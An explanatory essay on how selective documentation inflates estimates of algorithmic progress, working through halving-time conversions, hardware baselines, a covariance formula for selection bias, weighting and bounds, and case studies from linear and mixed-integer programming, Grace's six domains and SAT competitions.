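# Selection effects in measurements of algorithmic progress

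## What is algorithmic progress, and how is it compared with hardware?

Algorithmic progress is a fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed result through better methods rather than better machines. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and a problem is an exact statement of the input and the required output. For example, the input might be a list of names, and the output the same names in alphabetical order. Many algorithms can sort such a list, some in far fewer steps than others. Computer scientists have found better algorithms since the 1940s, while chips have also become faster, and anyone forecasting AI has to decide how much each contributes.

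If researchers write up only the problems whose algorithms kept improving, the average rate across those problems may not be representative of algorithms in general, or of AI. Evidence of algorithmic progress has often been selected in this way. In 2010 a council of scientific advisers to the US president wrote that in many areas the gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, point out that the supporting data came from linear solvers, programs for a single kind of optimisation problem. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, raise a similar worry about AI, that the problems attracting heavy investment may be disproportionately the ones on which researchers are already making progress.

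The size of the distortion depends on how many unrecorded problems saw no algorithmic progress. It also matters which rates are being compared, because researchers measure both algorithmic and hardware progress in several ways.

### Operations, running time and training compute

Theorists count the operations an algorithm needs as a function of the size of its input, n. Sherry and Thompson give the example of sorting 1,000 filenames with a simple method that takes 0.5(n² + n) operations, or 500,500. By convention, theorists drop the constant and the smaller term and write O(n²), which means that for large inputs the count never exceeds some constant times n². Better sorting methods need on the order of n log n operations. Ignoring constants, they reduce the count for 1,000 items from a million to about 10,000, a factor of 100. For a million items, they reduce it from a trillion to about 20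 million, a factor of 50,000. A rate of progress on this measure is therefore hard to interpret without a problem size.

To get a yearly rate, Sherry and Thompson divide the old operation count by the new one and spread the ratio evenly over t years:

yearly improvement = (old operations ÷ new operations)^(1/t) − 1

They apply it to algorithm families, each made up of all the algorithms that solve the same stated problem. One family finds the stretch of a list of n numbers with the largest sum. Its first algorithm, in 1977, took on the order of n³ operations. By 1982 there was one that took on the order of n, and the operation count has not improved since. For a list of 1,000 numbers, that is a millionfold reduction. The average improvement is a factor of nearly 16 a year over those five years, but 39% a year over the 42 years to 2019. Algorithms tend to improve in large, infrequent jumps,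 so the measured rate depends heavily on the start and end dates.

An algorithm can also improve in theory without speeding up any real program. The theoretically fastest ways of multiplying matrices have constant factors so large that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them. To check whether this was typical, they reconstructed fuller step counts for 65% of their algorithm families. The constants had barely grown on average, so matrix multiplication seems to be an exception.

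A more practical approach is to time old and new programs on the same machine. Hernandez and Brown describe such a test for mixed-integer programming, the problem of choosing the best values for a set of quantities when some of them must be whole numbers. The test ran successive releases of commercial solvers on 1,892 problems, using the same hardware throughout. It stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, so a solver that would have needed a month was scored the same as one that would have needed nine hours. This made the older, weaker releases look better than they were and reduced the measured progress.

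Timing also lets researchers compare algorithmic progress directly with hardware progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment on Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. The experimenters ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, which suggests that on this task two decades of better software helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

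Neither approach transfers easily to AI. A modern AI system is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers by running the network over many examples. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. For language models, Ho and colleagues approximate training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

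Sorting has an exact answer, and the length of the list is an obvious measure of its difficulty. But as Hernandez and Brown explain, a neural network produces approximate answers to tasks whose difficulty nobody can state as a single number. They therefore hold the score constant and measure the training compute needed to reach it. The score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For language models it is often the loss, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. A model that gave a probability of one in eight to every token that came next would have a loss of about 2.1, the natural logarithm of 8. If the probability were one in four, the loss would be about 1.4.

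Hernandez and Brown fixed their target at 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, counting a prediction as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. AlexNet, the network that sparked wide interest in the field in 2012, had this accuracy. For each later network, they multiplied the FLOP per training image by the number of images in one pass through the data, and then by the number of passes it took to match AlexNet. They measured progress by how much this product fell over the years.

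This method can't distinguish better training data from a better algorithm, because both let a model reach the target with less compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress in AI therefore usually include improvements in data. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes "algorithmic progress" as something of a misnomer and "software progress" as the better term.

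Counting FLOP also misses some real improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Flash Attention, which makes language models run faster without changing the number of FLOP.

### From a halving time to a yearly factor

AI researchers tend to report a halving time, the time in which the computation needed for a fixed result falls by half. Some call the same figure a doubling time, because efficiency doubles as the required compute halves. If the halving time is h months, a year contains 12/h halvings, and the yearly factor is

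2^(12/h)

With a halving time of h = 16 months, which Hernandez and Brown report for image classifiers, the yearly factor is 2^0.75, or about 1.68. With h = 8 months, roughly what Ho and colleagues report for language models, it is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, because halving h squares the yearly factor.

| Halving time | Yearly factor | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 | 32 |
| 16 months | 1.68 | 181 |
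| 12 months | 2.00 | 1,024 |
| 8 months | 2.83 | 32,768 |

Percentages can mislead because the same rate of progress can be stated as two different ones. At a factor of 1.68 a year, a given amount of compute does 68% more each year, but the compute needed for the same result falls by only about 40%.

### Hardware baselines

The 24-month row represents the traditional view of hardware progress. Moore's law began as an observation about the number of transistors on a chip, which for a long time doubled roughly every two years, and many writers use the name for any two-year doubling in computing. OpenAI, which published Hernandez and Brown's study, compared the study's 44-fold fall in training compute over seven years with the 11-fold improvement that Moore's law would give through three and a half doublings. OpenAI used Moore's law to mean that the computation a dollar buys doubles steadily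 every two years, and noted that the actual trend had recently slowed.

Sherry and Thompson use a different baseline, the speed of chips on the SPECint benchmark. SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, is a non-profit that maintains sets of standard programs for testing computers. The integer set, SPECint, includes data compression, compilers and a board game. To score a machine, a tester divides the time a reference computer took on each program by the time the new machine takes, and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. In one of SPEC's examples, the reference computer took 37,556 seconds and the tested system about 2,956, for a ratio of 12.7. The tester must compile the programs from source code, so a better compiler can raise the score of an unchanged chip, which means this hardware baseline includes some software progress.

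For AI, the more relevant baseline is usually price-performance. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines it as the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys in a GPU, the type of chip most developers use to train AI systems. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. It was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and real workloads can run much slower.

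Whether algorithms appear to have improved faster than hardware can depend on which of these baselines is used. Chip speed on SPECint grew by around 50% a year between 1986 and the early 2000s, but by only a few percent a year in the late 2010s. An algorithm family improving at a steady 20% a year would have improved much more slowly than hardware in the first period and much faster in the second.

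Algorithmic progress is also compared with growth in training compute, and people sometimes mistake this for a comparison with hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Most of that growth comes from developers buying more chips and running them for longer, so it reflects spending at least as much as engineering. An algorithmic gain of 2.8 times a year is much faster than the improvement in chip price-performance, at 1.49 times a year, but much slower than the growth in training compute. The same estimate could therefore lead one writer to call algorithms "faster than hardware" and another to call them "less important than compute".

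Dollar costs are an even less direct measure of algorithmic progress, because they also depend on factors other than algorithms. Hernandez and Brown mention a public contest, DawnBench, in which entrants cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The FLOP needed to reach that accuracy had fallen only about tenfold, and over a longer period. Cheaper cloud computing, better chips and fuller use of each chip's capacity also contributed to the savings.

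### Effective compute and the cost of a wrong rate

Forecasters combine the two kinds of progress using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data. A developer with ten times the compute of an earlier one, and methods that need a quarter as much compute for the same result, has 40 times the effective compute. If each year's methods reach a fixed performance with half the compute of the year before, effective compute doubles every 12 months, even if the hardware stays the same (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*).

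In an early estimate of this kind, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the growth in compute used by the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 (300,000-fold) by the improvement in efficiency on their image task (25-fold). They estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold, and describe this as the more speculative part of their work. The estimate assumes that the efficiency gain on one image benchmark also applies to the largest systems of the day, many of which played games or processed language. If efficiency improved more on image classification than on those other tasks, the estimate is too large by the same proportion.

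Forecasters need the rate of algorithmic progress to estimate when developers could afford to train a system of a given ability, and how soon others could do the same with smaller budgets. The rate also matters to the debate over whether AI that does AI research would set off a rapid cycle of self-improvement. Gundlach and colleagues observe that many forecasts, including the *AI 2027* scenario, assume smooth exponential gains in training efficiency.

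A small error in an estimated exponential growth rate compounds over time. Suppose the true gain is 1.5-fold a year and a forecaster believes it is 2-fold. After one year the forecast is too high by a third. After ten years the true gain is about 58-fold and the forecast is 1,024-fold, too high by a factor of nearly 18. Mistaking a 16-month halving time for an 8-month one would make the ten-year forecast too high by a factor of 181.

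The effect of this error on a forecast date depends on how fast training compute is growing. Suppose a capability requires a millionfold increase in effective compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the forecaster who uses a rate of 2 expects the capability in 6 years, when it would actually take about 6.9. If budgets stop growing and training compute rises only with chip price-performance, by a factor of 1.49 a year, the forecaster expects it in 12.7 years, when it would actually take 17.2. The same error in the algorithmic rate matters more in the second case because algorithms supply a larger share of the growth.

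## How does documenting only the problems that improve distort the average?

When researchers mostly write up the problems that improve, the measured average rate of improvement is too high even if every published figure is exact, so checking individual figures won't reveal the error. This distortion is a selection effect, which arises when what gets into the data depends on the quantity researchers want to measure.

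A short calculation gives its size. Let g be the yearly improvement on a problem and s(g) the probability that somebody documents a problem improving at that rate. E[...] stands for an average over all problems, documented or not. Problems enter the record in proportion to s(g), so the average rate in the record is

documented mean = E[g × s] ÷ E[s]

The covariance of two quantities, written Cov(g, s), is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to rise together. Replacing E[g × s] with E[g] × E[s] + Cov(g, s) gives

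documented mean = E[g] + Cov(g, s) ÷ E[s]

E[g] is the true mean, which the forecaster wants to know. The covariance is positive if faster-improving problems are more likely to be documented, negative if they are less likely to be, and zero if speed makes no difference on average. E[s] is the share of all problems that researchers document. If every problem's chance of documentation fell by half, the covariance and E[s] would both fall by half and the distortion would stay the same. The average is therefore distorted when the chance of documentation varies with how fast problems improve, and not simply because few problems are documented.

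Survey statisticians have long worked with the same relation, because people who answer a questionnaire may differ from those who don't. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) refers to a 1988 paper by Bethlehem for it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact version that uses the cases that actually entered a dataset instead of their probabilities:

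error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the dataset, σ is the standard deviation of the values, and ρ is the correlation between a case's value and its presence in the dataset. Even a tiny ρ can greatly reduce accuracy when the population is large. Meng uses a survey about the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With that ρ, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. Similarly, collecting more algorithms would not remove the bias if the larger collection favoured fast-improving problems as strongly as the smaller one.

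### An example with ten problems

Imagine a field with ten problems. Half of them never improve, and those are the ones researchers are least likely to write about.

| Yearly improvement | Number of problems | Chance of documentation | Expected number documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The true mean is (5 × 0 + 3 × 20 + 2 × 100) ÷ 10, or 26% a year. In the record, the expected total improvement is 1.5 × 20 + 1.8 × 100 = 210 points, spread over an expected 3.8 problems, which gives a documented mean of about 55%. (This is the long-run figure for a large field with the same proportions. A record of three or four problems would vary a lot around it.)

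The formula gives the same answer. The average of g × s is 21 points and the product of the averages is 26 × 0.38, or 9.88, so the covariance is 11.12. Dividing the covariance by 0.38 gives a distortion of about 29 points, and adding that to 26 gives 55. Over ten years, 26% a year compounds to a tenfold gain and 55% a year to about eightyfold.

Using the median instead of the mean doesn't remove the distortion. The true median is 10%, halfway between the fifth problem at 0% and the sixth at 20%. Static problems make up half of all cases but only about 13% of the record, so the recorded median rises to 20%. It moves by fewer points than the mean but still doubles.

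### Correcting the average when the chances are known

If the forecaster knows each problem's chance s of being documented, they can correct the average by counting each documented case 1/s times. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. A documented static problem with a chance of 0.1 counts as ten such problems, nine of which are probably missing from the record. In the example, the 0.5 static problems count as 5, the 1.5 moderate ones as 3 and the 1.8 fast ones as 2, which restores the original ten problems and the true mean of 26%. The forecaster needs only the relative chances, because doubling all the weights leaves the average unchanged.

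The corrected mean is sensitive to the chances assumed for the cases least likely to be documented, because those cases carry the largest weights. If the forecaster believed that static problems had a 0.2 chance of being documented instead of 0.1, the corrected mean would be about 35%. With a chance of 0.05, it would be about 17%. The record offers little help in choosing between these chances because, as Meng points out, a sample contains only cases that were included, so it has no direct information about how inclusion depends on the value.

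*Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* defines publication bias as occurring when a study's chance of being published depends on its results. Outsiders can measure this unusually well for drug trials, because companies seeking approval in the United States must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises a study that compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the matching journal articles. Of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive, 37 were published. Of the other 36, only 14 were published, and 11 of those articles conveyed a positive result. A reader of the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%.

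Weighting would have fixed only part of this. If all 14 of those articles had reported their results faithfully, 37 of 51 published trials would have been positive, or 73%, and weighting by the two publication rates would have lowered that to 51%. Weighting could not have corrected the 11 articles that presented a negative or doubtful trial as a success. The bias has since shrunk but not disappeared. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals reported all 15 positive trials in line with the FDA's conclusions, but only 7 of the 15 negative ones. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data.

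The FDA's files act as a sampling frame, a list from which cases are drawn, and that list is fixed before anyone knows the results. Nobody keeps a similar list of attempts to improve algorithms.

Without a register, researchers can sometimes estimate selection from repeat experiments. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) starts from the fact that if journals published everything, a large original result followed by a small replication would be as common as the reverse. If the first pattern is ten times as common among published studies, large results must have been ten times as likely to be published. Applying this idea to experimental economics and psychology, the paper estimates that statistically significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. This method seems hard to apply to algorithms, because the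 history of sorting algorithms can't be repeated the way a laboratory experiment can be repeated on new subjects.

### Bounds when some problems never appear

Weighting fails completely when some problems have no chance of documentation. No weight can bring back a case that is never in the data. Suppose that in the example nobody ever records a static problem. The best the forecaster can do with the remaining five, even with perfect weights, is recover their own mean, (3 × 20 + 2 × 100) ÷ 5, or 52%. The true mean over all ten problems is

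true mean = (share seen × mean of seen) + (share unseen × mean of unseen)

and the data contain nothing about the last term.

Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data narrow it to a range but not to a single value. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) uses missing outcomes as a basic example. A larger sample doesn't reduce the range to a point, because it adds missing outcomes along with observed ones. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the usual procedure, which is to start with what the data alone imply and then report how much each further assumption narrows the range. For the ten problems, with the static half unseen, that procedure gives the following results.

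| Assumption about the unseen half | Range for the true mean |
|---|---|
| Rates are not negative | 26% or more |
| No problem improves faster than the fastest one seen (100%) | 26% to 76% |
| Their mean lies between 0 and the mean of those seen (52%) | 26% to 52% |
| They resemble the problems seen | 52% |

The lower limit of zero is easy to defend for algorithms, because the old method remains available if a new one is worse. There is no natural upper limit. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds of this kind don't apply to outcomes without limits, so the forecaster has to choose an upper limit. Setting it at 52% means assuming that unseen problems did not, on average, improve faster than the recorded ones, which is plausible if people mostly notice success.

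Averaging the published cases and applying the result to the whole field relies on the assumption in the last row, which statisticians call "missing at random". Manski considers it rarely credible for data that don't come from a well-run experiment. The table also illustrates his "law of decreasing credibility", the principle that stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but make them less credible.

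Bounds are often too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case bounds for surveys in the 1950s and later played them down for this reason. The bounds widen as the share of unseen problems grows. The range from the third row would be 47% to 52% if a tenth of the problems were unseen, and 5% to 52% if nine-tenths were. The difficulty is worse for algorithms because the forecaster often doesn't know the unseen share. Andrews and Kasy distinguish data in which missing studies leave a trace, such as an entry in a register, from data in which they leave none. A collection of well-known algorithmic successes is the second kind, and without a count of the missing problems, the lower bound falls towards zero.

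### How selection gets into the record

The formula compresses everything into a single probability, s, but several different processes can make the record unrepresentative, and they need different remedies.

The simplest cause of the distortion is salience. People write and lecture about striking results, so fast progress gets documented more often, even when no one intends to mislead. Research on machine-learning methods for the equations of fluid flow illustrates how lopsided a literature can become. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles comparing the speed of such a method with that of a standard one. Of these, 76 reported that the new method was better, and only four reported that it was worse.

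Salience can also bias the average downward, since some problems are famous because nobody can make progress on them. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, allows for bias in either direction. If the static problems in the example were notorious and had a 0.9 chance of being documented, while the others had a 0.5 chance, the documented mean would be about 19%, below the true mean of 26%.

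A writer who already knows the results can add a second layer of selection by choosing which ones to report. Suppose someone draws three problems at random from a large field with the same proportions as the example, and reports only the one that improved most. There is a 49% chance that at least one of the three is improving at 100% a year, and the reported rate averages about 57%. This choice alone can therefore distort the average as much as the unequal chances did, even when the three problems were a fair sample. Choosing the problems to report before looking at the results prevents this.

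Selection can also act on periods of time within a single problem. If researchers stop updating a series once it stalls, the data omit the flat years. The largest-sum problem, for example, would seem to have improved far faster if its record had ended in 1982, when the gains stopped. But some series end early for other reasons. For *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost histories for 66 technologies, chosen mainly by availability. Many of their series on chemicals end together because they came from a book published in 1972.

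In AI, a series often ends because progress was too fast. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) observes that researchers abandon easier datasets for harder ones, which makes it difficult to follow progress over long periods. Benchmarks also saturate toward the end of their use, when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate systems. A system that improves from 98% to 99% has halved its errors, but its score has risen by only one percentage point. Further gains may not show up in the scores at all. Both effects can hide progress, as the 30,000-second limit did in the test of commercial solvers.

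The measured gain also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used for comparison. If the reference was ten times slower than the best method of its day, the measured gain is ten times too large. Spread over ten years, that error would make an algorithm family with no progress seem to improve by 26% a year.

This kind of error may be common. Of the 76 articles in which a machine-learning method outperformed a standard one, McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough method with a standard solver running at much higher accuracy, although the standard solver could also have run faster at lower accuracy. Others used an inefficient standard solver. When the two researchers repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method performed better in seven. The articles with fair comparisons also tended to report smaller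 gains, as one would expect if weak baselines partly explain the large ones. The articles cover only one area of computational physics, so the 79% doesn't show how common weak baselines are in research on sorting or language models.

Measuring a problem can also speed up progress on it, because a public score attracts researchers and money. The gain is real and useful to developers who need that exact task, but unmeasured tasks may not have improved as much. In the worst case, the gain is specific to the test. *Measurement in AI Policy* warns that work on a single dataset can lead to overfitting, in which a system learns the peculiarities of the data rather than the general task. Inverse-probability weighting doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that documented problems can stand in for similar undocumented ones, and the extra effort has made them dissimilar.

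Estimates based on many language models may also be biased, because developers with better algorithms may systematically choose larger or smaller training runs. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) gives reasons to expect a bias in either direction.

### Which problems should the sample represent?

So far the true mean has meant the average over all problems, each counted equally. Few forecasters want that number. Someone interested in the economy might weight each problem by the computing time people spend on it. Suppose that in the example the static problems take up 20% of computing time, the moderate ones 30% and the fast ones 50%. The weighted average is then 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 100, or 56%. The documented mean of 55% nearly matches this, although it is more than twice the unweighted mean for the whole field. The match is a coincidence of the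 numbers, but it shows that a sample is biased or unbiased only relative to the quantity being estimated. Meng similarly says that data quality has meaning only for a particular study.

Patents offer a real case in which the average depends on which technologies it is meant to cover. Long-run performance measurements exist for just over 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of US patents. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) divided nearly the whole US patent system into 1,757 technologies. They estimated each one's rate of improvement from how central its patents were in the citation network, using 30 measured technologies to calibrate the relationship. The average estimated rate was 19% a year, and about 83% of the technologies had estimated rates below 25% a year.

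Among the 50 technologies with the most patents, only 27 have estimated improvement rates below 25%, and the average rate is about 46%. Several of the largest are fast-improving kinds of software, such as network and data management. The rate for the technologies that attract the most patents is therefore more than twice the rate for the typical technology. Both rates are predicted from citations rather than measured from performance, and Singh and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a technology's number of patents and its rate of improvement across the full set.

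Deliberately selecting on the outcome can be reasonable too. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. On a logarithmic scale, the trends they list show costs falling by an average of roughly 11% a year for the 53 they kept and 9% for all 66. They wanted to know how well one can forecast technologies that are improving, so the smaller set was the right one to use. It would mislead anyone estimating how a newly invented technology is likely to fare, because nobody can tell in advance which group it will join.

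An average over many problems is less useful to a forecaster who cares about a single system, such as the next generation of language models. A fair sample of all algorithm families would consist mostly of problems unrelated to training neural networks. Measurements of language models are more relevant, even though people made them partly because language models were advancing. But if the forecaster picked the system because it had improved quickly, some of that speed may have come from a lucky run of discoveries, and future progress may be slower.

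Hernandez and Brown's halving time for image classifiers can therefore be a good estimate for forecasting the compute needed to train such classifiers but a poor one for forecasting AI in general.

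## What did the best-known examples show, and how were they chosen?

In 2010, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology claimed that algorithmic gains had vastly exceeded hardware gains in many areas. The claim appeared in *Designing a Digital Future*, a review of US government funding for computing research, under the heading "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law". It rests largely on a single optimisation problem. The council mentioned speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics planning, but thought progress in those areas was hard to quantify. Its figures all came from optimisation, and from one researcher, Martin Grötschel of the Zuse Institute in Berlin. The review recommended more federal money for computing research, so the council had a reason to prefer a striking case.

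### One production-planning problem

Grötschel's example was a production-planning model solved by linear programming, which finds the best values for a set of quantities under linear constraints. He said solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

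These numbers almost certainly come from an experiment by Robert Bixby, a developer of commercial solvers. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes starting the 1988 release of the solver CPLEX on a 2 GHz Pentium 4 in November 2002, using a model with about 400,000 constraints and 1.6 million variables. The run took 29.8 days. On the same type of machine, the 1997 release took 1.5 hours and the 2003 release took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 release. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years, so the 82-year figure looks like a calculation that used a round number for hardware speedup, not a time recorded in 1988.

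The algorithmic factor, at least, is a real measurement on fixed hardware. It shows that software can improve far more than processors over 15 years on a large practical problem. The method was always the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947, so the gain came from better ways of carrying it out. But one case can't show how common such gains are, and Grace thinks Grötschel very likely chose this one because its speedup was large.

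Bixby also measured a whole set of linear programs, which gives some indication of how unusual the production-planning model was. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that between 1988 and 2004 the average gain across the set was 3,300-fold from algorithms and 1,600-fold from machines. The algorithmic gain on the production-planning model was about 13 times this average. Algorithms contributed about twice as much as hardware across the set, compared with 43 times as much on that model. The average gains work out to 66% a year for algorithms and 59% for machines, so "vastly exceeded" does not describe the average well.

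The dates were favourable too. The comparison starts with the first release of CPLEX and ends in 2003, and Bixby says that linear programming algorithms have improved little since 2004.

### Many problems instead of one

The council quoted a second figure from Grötschel, a 30,000-fold algorithmic gain in mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2008. This closely matches the 29,530-fold speedup that Bixby found by running successive CPLEX releases on 1,852 practical models and multiplying the speedups from each release to the next. He had started with a library of 2,791 models and removed, among others, 559 that were too easy and 22 that were too hard. Hernandez and Brown appear to discuss the same benchmark, although they give 1,892 models. They note that its designer ran a company selling a mixed-integer programming solver, and so had an incentive to demonstrate large gains.

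Comparing the oldest and newest releases directly gave a much smaller speedup. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Lodi, who compared the 1991 and 2007 releases on 1,734 models and found an average speedup of 67.9 times. Over those 16 years, Bixby's figure amounts to 90% a year and Lodi's to 30%. Lodi's is probably too low, because the old release solved only 15% of the models within the time limit. Bixby's may be too high, because multiplying the speedups between successive releases can combine gains that occurred on different models at different times.

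Koch and colleagues ran their own comparison on a single modern computer. For each problem, they compared the best time from any old solver, released around 2001, with the best time from any new one, released by 2020. To measure hardware separately, they ran an old solver on both a Pentium III and the modern machine. They concluded that hardware had become about 20 times faster (16% a year), and that algorithms had become about 9 times faster for linear programs (12% a year) and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones (22% a year). The new solvers could use eight processor cores at once and most of the old ones only one, so the algorithmic figures include some benefit from newer hardware.

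The fiftyfold gain covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems, out of 339, that both generations could solve within a day. In the newest of the three problem collections the study used, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems even on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149. The true speedup for them is unknown because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed.

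One option is to treat each unsolved problem as if the solver had finished it at the time limit, but then the speedup depends on the limit. On the newest collection, Koch and colleagues get an average speedup of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. If they count each failure as ten times the 24-hour limit, a common scoring rule, the figure rises to 1,647. They therefore report the factor of 50 and the number of newly solvable problems separately, and say that the factor considerably understates progress.

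Koch and colleagues' sample also has gaps in the other direction, because it leaves out 12 problems that the new solvers could not finish within six hours, including four from a 2003 collection that nobody had yet solved. Problems like these, which show no progress, are easy to leave out of a record. Koch and colleagues also acknowledge that developers have tuned recent solvers to these published collections, which may exaggerate the gains.

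Choosing problems by difficulty can change the measured speedup by more than any of this. An earlier study, published by Bixby and others in 2004, covered 758 mixed-integer models. The average speedup over five years was about 12-fold, but it was 528-fold for models that had taken the older release more than 27 hours. Hard problems may really have gained more, but picking problems on which the old solver was slow also favours those on which it did unusually badly.

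*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates that hardware and algorithms together have made mixed-integer solvers about 1,000 to 1 million times faster since the early 2000s. Koch and colleagues' estimate of 1,000 is at the bottom of that range. Solvers have also begun to use GPUs effectively for linear programs, which none of the leading ones did in 2020.

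### Grace's six domains

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was an early attempt to examine progress in several fields to inform AI forecasts. She describes it as a collection of first glances, focused on areas where improvement is easy to measure. Some of her data came from contests, and some from people arguing that progress had been fast.

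| Domain | Main data | Reported progress | How the cases entered the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | Competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011 | 5–15% a year in the summary, 12–29% in the detailed tables | Organisers set the problems before the contests |
| Chess and Go | Rating lists, matches and online play | About 50 Elo points a year in chess and one stone a year in Go, with hardware responsible for roughly half | Enthusiasts had tracked both games for decades |
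| Factoring large numbers | Lists of records | About 5.5 more digits a year, with software's share unclear | Record-keepers list only successes |
| Physics simulation | A 2004 report making the case for large-scale simulation | About half from software | The report's authors probably picked examples that showed progress |
| Mixed-integer programming | Tests of successive commercial solvers | Speed roughly doubled each year | The field attracted attention after it had improved |
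| Machine learning | Contests and published scores in speech, parsing, translation and vision | Steeply diminishing gains in accuracy, but faster recent progress on some vision tasks | Mostly standard benchmarks |

Elo points measure playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above another should score about 76% against them. A stone is a unit of handicap in Go.

Grace concludes that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. This range appears to be an overall judgement rather than a calculated average across the domains, and several of the underlying divisions between hardware and algorithms are rough. In factoring, the computing time spent on a record had grown about 10,000-fold since 1990, so records for longer numbers did not necessarily reflect better algorithms. In chess, one set of estimates implied that software had contributed almost nothing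 between 1978 and 1989, which Grace found implausible. Software did contribute in the later period, since a leading program of 2013 was rated 256 points above the best program of 2006 on equal hardware.

The satisfiability results don't clearly support Grace's overall range. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years cuts running times by about 29% a year. Grace's summary gives a yearly cut of 5–15% from better algorithms, which is less than half as much progress as hardware's when both are counted in doublings of speed. Her tables give 12–29%, which is between 37% and 99% as much. Her most carefully selected data therefore fall either below her overall range or mostly within it, depending on which of her figures one uses.

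AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on AI forecasts, nevertheless repeated the headline number "with low confidence" in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) and noted that nobody had updated it since 2013. Ajeya Cotra later drew on Grace's work in a forecast of AI.

### Competitions and examples chosen afterwards

Satisfiability is the only domain where Grace could compare problems set in advance with problems chosen afterwards. Satisfiability competitions ran many solvers on the same problems under fixed time limits. Grace found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one solver finished. On average, the best time fell by 35% over two years, or 19% a year.

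For comparison, she used seven problems that the researcher João Marques-Silva had selected to show how quickly solvers were improving. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, an average fall of 82% a year. Even this collection included a problem that no solver in any year could finish within 3,000 seconds.

Selection may explain only part of the gap between 19% and 82%, because the two sets of results also differ in other ways. Nobody recorded which computers produced Marques-Silva's times, so faster chips may account for part of the fall. The competitions used the same processors in 2007 and 2009, and similar ones in 2011.

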